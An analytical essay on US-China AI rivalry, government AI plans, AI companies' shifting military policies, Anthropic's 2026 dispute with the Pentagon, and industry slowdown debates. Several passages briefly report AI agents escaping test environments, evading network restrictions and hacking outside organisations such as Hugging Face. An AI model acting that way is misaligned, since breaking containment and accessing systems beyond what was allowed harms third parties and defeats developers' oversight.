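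The administration's 2026 budget request was less generous to science than the promises in its Genesis order suggest. It would have cut the National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research, by more than half, though it protected AI funding. Congress rejected most of the cut.

| Document or budget | Welfare | Ideological | Military | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2017 plan | Medicine, schools, elderly care | Monitoring the public mood | Technology shared with the army | 1 trillion yuan industry by 2030 |
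| AI Plus | Better public services | AI in governance | Not a main aim | 90% adoption by 2030 |
| Five-year plan recommendations | AI in public services | Social stability | Unmanned and "intelligent" forces | Independence in chips and software |
| Manufacturing package | Indirect | Not a main aim | Not a main aim | 1,000 industrial agents by 2027 |
| US AI Action Plan | Retraining, science | Checks on Chinese models | Wider use in the armed forces | Data centres, exports |
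| US neutrality order | None | Conditions on federal purchases | Allows exceptions for national security | Contracts for firms that comply |
| Genesis Mission | Energy and biotechnology research | None | National security research | Manufacturing, chips |
| Pentagon 2026 request | None | None | $13.4 billion for autonomy | Contracts for suppliers |

### Is China racing for general AI?

People who say China is "racing" usually mean it wants to build AGI or superintelligence before the United States does. Others think it mainly wants to spread useful AI through its economy, as Chan argued to Congress.

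The best evidence for a race comes from companies and researchers. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company is pursuing AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a research centre with government support, is trying to reach AGI with methods that rely less on huge language models. In 2023 its director, Zhu Songchun, urged the government to give AGI the priority it once gave nuclear weapons and satellites.

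But Zhu was asking for a national crash programme, which suggests he didn't think one existed. The government's own words are ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top policy body, said China should attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot.

Beijing's plans mostly support the view that it wants AI to be widely used. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should focus on applications, and the targets in AI Plus measure adoption rather than how capable the best model is. Alibaba plans to invest about $18 billion a year. The four American companies in Chan's comparison plan to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026, about nine times as much.

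Export controls and scarcer capital limit what Chinese companies can spend, so the spending gap is weaker evidence than China's reluctance to buy chips it is allowed to buy. A government that expected superintelligence within a couple of years, and thought whoever built it first would dominate the world, would presumably want every chip it could get. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that there was a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build up their own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

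That argument has its own problems. Bessent has a political interest in playing down how many American chips go to China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and have allegedly smuggled others into China, so at least some developers want more computing power than they can get at home. Beijing could also be preparing for a longer race, in which building its own chip industry matters more than avoiding a year or two of delay.

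It's hard to tell whether a country is racing for AGI or trying to spread AI, because both aims need nearly the same things: chips, electricity, engineers and a good general model. Suppose a company uses 70 of its 100 units of compute to answer customers' questions and 30 to train its next model. If it reversed those shares to race for AGI, its chip purchases and buildings would look the same. Better evidence of a race would be a government moving chips from several companies into one project, or letting popular products get worse to free up compute for training. A country can also spread AI now and join a race later, using the engineers and data centres it has built up.

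Published evidence suggests that several Chinese companies aim to build AGI, while the state's main priority is wide adoption of AI. Outsiders can't rule out a secret state project, but a large one would compete for chips that China is short of. American official documents don't clearly commit the government to building AGI either. The stated goal is dominance in AI, and the Trump administration has renamed AI "super intelligence", so even a promise to win at superintelligence may refer to today's chatbots.

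### Where rivalry enters a decision

Rivalry affects American policy most visibly when officials decide whether to regulate. In June 2026 Bessent said that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* describes officials as wary of undercutting the American lead, even after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Hegseth similarly wrote in his January strategy that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend.

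Trump softened his tone slightly in an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November. He said "I don't mind guardrails" but didn't want regulations to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He also said that "China has no guardrails" and "if we don't have it, China's going to have it", quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

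In models of a trust dilemma, a leader who is sure that the other side won't hold back has no reason to hold back either, so Trump's belief about China matters as much as his view of the danger. His belief is wrong as he stated it, because China requires security assessments for many AI services. But those assessments mainly control content and wouldn't necessarily stop a laboratory from building a dangerous model, so a more careful version of his claim could be right.

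Rivalry with China may not be the main reason Trump is reluctant to regulate AI. He has long preferred to let technology companies police themselves, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment depend on the AI boom continuing. Fear of China is a convenient argument for a policy he might have chosen anyway. Domestic politics could also explain why he became more open to safeguards. His party had just lost both houses of Congress, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), and he offered to work with the Democrats on them.

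Eleven days after the interview, Trump spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports the phrase as "any form of globalist regulation". Opposing "globalist" regulation would mean rejecting only international control, whereas opposing "robust" regulation would also mean ruling out strong rules at home, which would be hard to reconcile with the interview.

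American chip policy gives a clearer example, because its stated purpose is to hold China back. Early in Trump's second term, his administration promoted chip exports. By August 2026 it was alarmed enough about Chinese progress to consider banning Chinese models, according to Mint's *How America’s dizzying AI strategy plays into China’s hands*. In November it restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in overseas data centres. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent had pushed for action for months, but that Trump's courtship of Xi and advisers who doubted the value of commercial warfare had delayed it.

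### Beijing's answer to a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He called for the "open and inclusive" development of AI for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

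Besides proposing a slowdown, the Amodei essay that Guo rejected described a Chinese lead as a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials had little reason to welcome a proposal that would slow everyone down and preserve America's lead, whether they wanted superintelligence or better factories, so their answer doesn't show that China is racing. An offer to slow both countries and loosen chip controls would have been a better test of what Beijing wants.

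When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans wanted to talk about risks and the Chinese wanted the chip restrictions lifted, according to Kommersant. The two governments held no further meetings on AI under President Biden.

### The incident channel and the November meetings

Talks resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On the way home, he told reporters that the two countries would probably work together on limits for AI. Bessent said he didn't think there would be such discussions if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also expected the United States to put its values and best practices into the rules and then spread them worldwide. If American officials see it that way, they are talking to China partly to compete with it. The Board of Trade that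 came out of the summit seems not to cover AI or advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

Trump sounded much less interested by September. On the day of his Washington summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue of his presidency. The night after the summit, the White House announced that the two countries would hold the dialogue regularly and open a channel for AI incidents.

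The US-China channel for AI incidents could be useful even if the two governments distrust each other. OpenAI's agents have broken into outside websites, including an Australian government portal. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

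Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he highlighted a different result, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

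China's public account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency as reporting that Xi wanted the countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which doesn't necessarily refer to weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding isn't entirely new, since Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

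The promise of human involvement is easy to make. Any army can claim to keep it by putting one officer in front of a screen, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems. Generals also have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. The promise may still help by giving officials in both countries something to cite when a colleague proposes a fully automatic system. The Commerce Department had tightened its limits on renting chips three days before Trump and Xi met, and Bessent saw no contradiction between the agreement and continued competition.

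### Why weaker powers want AI

Countries that can't expect to win an AI race have other reasons to want the technology. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but Russia is short of advanced chips and its government now has more defensive aims. The government wants AI for the war in Ukraine, especially for drones, and it wants Russian chatbots because Putin thinks Western models carry Western values and neglect Russian culture. The Gulf states have money and energy but few people. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates see AI as a source of income after oil and a way to be useful to stronger countries. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns an AI company, Humain, and the Emirates plan an enormous data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with American chips. Their rulers could also use the technology for surveillance. Having some AI of their own gives all three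 countries some protection if a foreign supplier cuts them off, though the Gulf projects still need US permission to buy chips.

### How far to trust the documents

Governments know that foreigners read their plans. China promoted its "Made in China 2025" industrial strategy loudly until it alarmed Washington in 2018, then largely stopped using the name while continuing to support many of the same industries. An AI plan that emphasises hospitals and factories may likewise be partly a response to foreign suspicion. American documents are biased towards emphasising rivalry, because talk of a race with China helps officials win support from Congress. The two governments' accounts of the May summit also differed. The White House's summary named rare earths as an American concern, while China's main account left them out, the Council on Foreign Relations found.

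Military plans for AI are the least visible. China publishes little about its defence spending beyond the total, and the United States has a classified budget as well as a public one. A table of published commitments will therefore make both governments look more interested in welfare and commerce than they are.

A plan may also follow spending instead of guiding it. Chinese technology companies were already investing heavily in AI when the State Council published its 2017 plan, and local officials can relabel existing projects to match the latest slogan. The American AI Action Plan came with no money, and companies would have built most of their data centres without it. A commitment is more convincing if the government gave up something for it. By that standard, China's willingness to do without some American chips is stronger evidence of its priorities than its adoption targets are. American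 officials' decision to forgo chip sales is likewise stronger evidence than the word "race" in the Action Plan's title.

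## How rivalry has changed what AI companies do

AI companies' stated goals have shifted as US-China rivalry has grown. Two surveys recorded what developers wanted before that rivalry came to dominate discussion of AI.

### What AGI projects wanted in 2017 and 2020

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects to build AGI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, almost half of them in the United States and five in China. Better searching explains most of the increase, since the 2020 survey found 70 projects when it applied its new methods to 2017.

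A survey of AGI projects sorted their goals into six kinds: benefiting humanity, advancing knowledge, making money, helping animals, helping ecosystems, and benefiting advanced beings such as the AGI itself. It counted only explicit statements by each project and its team, so a company with a product to sell wasn't coded as seeking profit unless it said so. More than half of the projects said they wanted to benefit humanity, very few mentioned profit, and none gave military advantage as a goal.

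Fitzgerald and colleagues found that nine of the 72 projects had an identifiable link to a military, counting even grants for basic research. They listed the rest as "unspecified" unless the project said it didn't work with militaries, so nine is a minimum. They found no large government project and concluded that no government seemed to be pursuing AGI aggressively for strategic advantage. But they relied on public information and searched mainly in English, so they could have missed a secret project or a Chinese one.

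In 2020, an AI project with about 50 full-time staff counted as large. OpenAI, one of the four largest, was classed as a nonprofit but has since turned its business into a for-profit company. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Under the rules used to classify projects in 2020, all four companies would now count as having military connections. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat "autocratic adversaries", which would come close to a stated goal of military advantage under the same rules.

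### Four promises that companies changed

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cyber security tools it was building with DARPA. By the end of the year it was working with the defence company Anduril on protection against drones. OpenAI's first explanation didn't depend on rivalry with China, and there is no public sign that the government forced the change. The most likely reason seems to be that OpenAI wanted access to a large new customer.

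Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Two senior executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and their belief that democracies should lead. Google already had a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract, so its commercial interest in defence predated this explanation. Rivalry probably made the change easier to defend to staff.

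Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. It said this would support American security and help American open models stay ahead of Chinese ones. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. Meta gave Llama away, so revenue explains little of this decision. But it had a strong interest in preventing restrictions on open-weight models, and officials who use Llama are less likely to restrict it. Rivalry therefore mattered more to Meta's decision than to OpenAI's.

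Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer requires a pause if the company doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers paused, less careful ones would set the pace. This closely resembles the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows.

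The competitors include OpenAI and Google, so commercial rivalry would have been enough to cause this change without China. A pause would also have been expensive. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, an annual estimate based on current sales, rose from $14 billion in February to over $47 billion in May. Government pressure is a weaker explanation. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum on the day the new policy took effect, but the ultimatum concerned how the military could use Claude, and the company can't have rewritten its whole policy in a day.

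Companies have also cited the race when arguing about regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning to the government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the same officials that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Abiri thinks giving up safety rules for speed makes no sense, because the resulting lead doesn't last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That is good evidence against a lasting lead, but it doesn't show that slowing down would carry no risk, since a country with a 2% lead could lose it quickly.

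### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was one of the American military's closest AI suppliers before the two fell out. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, it demanded the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The demand was also general policy. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful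 use" into AI contracts.

Anthropic's two restrictions were narrow, and neither would have stopped the military from using Claude to analyse intelligence or plan an attack. Anthropic said that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that could disappear as models improve. It objected to surveillance on principle, but its restriction protected only Americans.

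The Pentagon's best argument was that an elected government should decide how its army fights, within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions but wanted to exclude two broad kinds of use. A promise to obey the law protects people only where the law does. For example, American agencies can buy some personal data without a warrant, and an AI system could combine it into detailed records of millions of people without necessarily breaking any law.

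Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept or lose its contract. Officials also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to support national defence. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused on 26 February.

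The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

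### What competitors did

Google, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply a new internal military network. OpenAI announced a deal for classified systems on the day of Hegseth's announcement. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems.

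Competition between American companies weakened Anthropic's position in its standoff with the Pentagon, regardless of what China was doing. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy criticised industry leaders for staying silent. Their silence made commercial sense, because a company that refuses alone loses a customer and barely inconveniences the Pentagon. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use worse models.

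Some customers preferred the refusal. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, and users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT to protest OpenAI's deal.

### Two court cases with opposite results

The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
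|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | Blocked it on 26 March | Refused to pause it |
| Main ruling | Struck it down on 27 August | Upheld it on 25 September by 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The California judge, Rita Lin, called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Washington court had called the harm to Anthropic mainly financial when it refused to pause the other designation (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

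In September the majority on the Washington appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a company does, not on its reasons. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection seems strong, because many software suppliers limit how customers use their products.

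Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

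For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, and contractors can't use it in their Pentagon work. The rest of the government can still buy it. On 27 October, Anthropic announced a 40% discount for government bodies and said about 500 federal, state and local organisations used Claude, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

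### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon contract was small for Anthropic. Even if paid in a single year, the full $200 million would have been about 1.4% of the company's February revenue run-rate. Anthropic says the ban cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure that no court has confirmed, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

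But Amodei couldn't have known in February that things would turn out so well. Hegseth's threat, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and also provide much of Anthropic's computing power. Because refusing was so risky, it is better evidence of what the company's leaders value than a mission statement. The refusal could still have been partly commercial, since it appealed to customers and to engineers who might otherwise have left.

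### Foreigners lose access to Claude for 18 days

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic switched them off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably check every user's nationality. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

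The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts said the aim was to keep Mythos away from the Chinese government. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 was for the general public, so customers unconnected to hacking also lost a tool they used. The episode reportedly renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American technology. It may also have helped Chinese developers, because no government can switch off a model that a foreign company has already downloaded.

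### Why Chinese companies give models away

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI all say they are pursuing AGI or something beyond it, but they seem to publish weights for different reasons.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing was more a matter of culture than of business. He thought keeping models closed protected a company only temporarily and that openness helped attract talented people. DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund, so it had less need than most start-ups to impress investors, which makes his explanation more believable.

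Alibaba has an obvious commercial reason to give away Qwen models. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that he wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away and earns money from the services around it, and Alibaba can likewise rent out the computers that run Qwen. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, closed. If its main purpose were to make foreigners dependent on Chinese AI, it would presumably have given away its best model.

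Moonshot kept its main models closed until DeepSeek's R1 drew attention away from its Kimi chatbot in early 2025. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 that July, and one of its engineers wrote that the first reason was to build a reputation. Competition with another Chinese company probably mattered more here than competition with the United States. Z.AI earned most of its revenue before its January 2026 stock market listing by installing models on customers' own computers, and releasing free weights advertises that service.

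Rivalry with the United States still makes releasing models openly more attractive to Chinese companies. Export controls leave them short of chips to serve customers, and customers who download a model run it on their own chips. Foreign companies that wouldn't send data to China may also be willing to run a Chinese model in their own countries.

The Chinese state supports these companies with investment and cheap computing power, and several city governments' funds have invested in Z.AI. In return, the companies have to censor their models, and officials press them to use Chinese chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, apparently because they might reveal secrets. So far, the Chinese government has found open weights useful. It might change its mind about a model that could be used to attack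 Chinese power stations as easily as American ones, and the companies would then have little choice but to keep the weights private.

### Whether calls to slow down are sincere

In 2026 American AI companies also did things that simple competition wouldn't explain. In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The evaluators were the only part that Anthropic committed to without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

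Making the slowdown depend on others is sensible if stopping alone achieves little, but it also benefits the leading company commercially. A company three months ahead would keep only one month of its lead if it paused alone for two months, but all three if everyone paused. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was trying to catch up, saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Elon Musk, whose company was also behind, agreed with Amodei, so a company's position in the race doesn't fully explain its view of a slowdown.

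Employees have made a similar appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter is evidence of what some staff want, but not of what their employers will do. Employers do have some reason to listen, because they compete fiercely for researchers.

The pauses are better evidence because they delayed the companies' own work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September another agent got around network restrictions, and OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models. It also reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, suspended outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Unlike the players in Gruetzemacher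 and colleagues' race games, these companies did delay for safety reasons.

The companies that paused also had more to lose. A company whose agents hack other businesses can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so even one that cared only about profit might have paused. The pauses show that competition doesn't always override safety, but because the incidents were public, we can't tell from them what a company would do about a danger that only its staff knew about.

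The White House accord of 29 September is much less demanding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with Trump on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. The companies gave up little by signing it, and it may help them argue against stricter rules. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation. That is harder to explain as an attempt to avoid oversight, though a single national law would also be easier for OpenAI to follow than many state laws.

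Anthropic's decisions in February are the best available test of whether non-commercial goals survive competition. Within two days, the company dropped its promise to pause and refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Keeping the limits put a contract and many business relationships at risk, but the company could still develop better models, whereas keeping the promise could have meant falling behind OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's leaders were evidently much less willing to give up their position at the frontier than to lose money for a principle.
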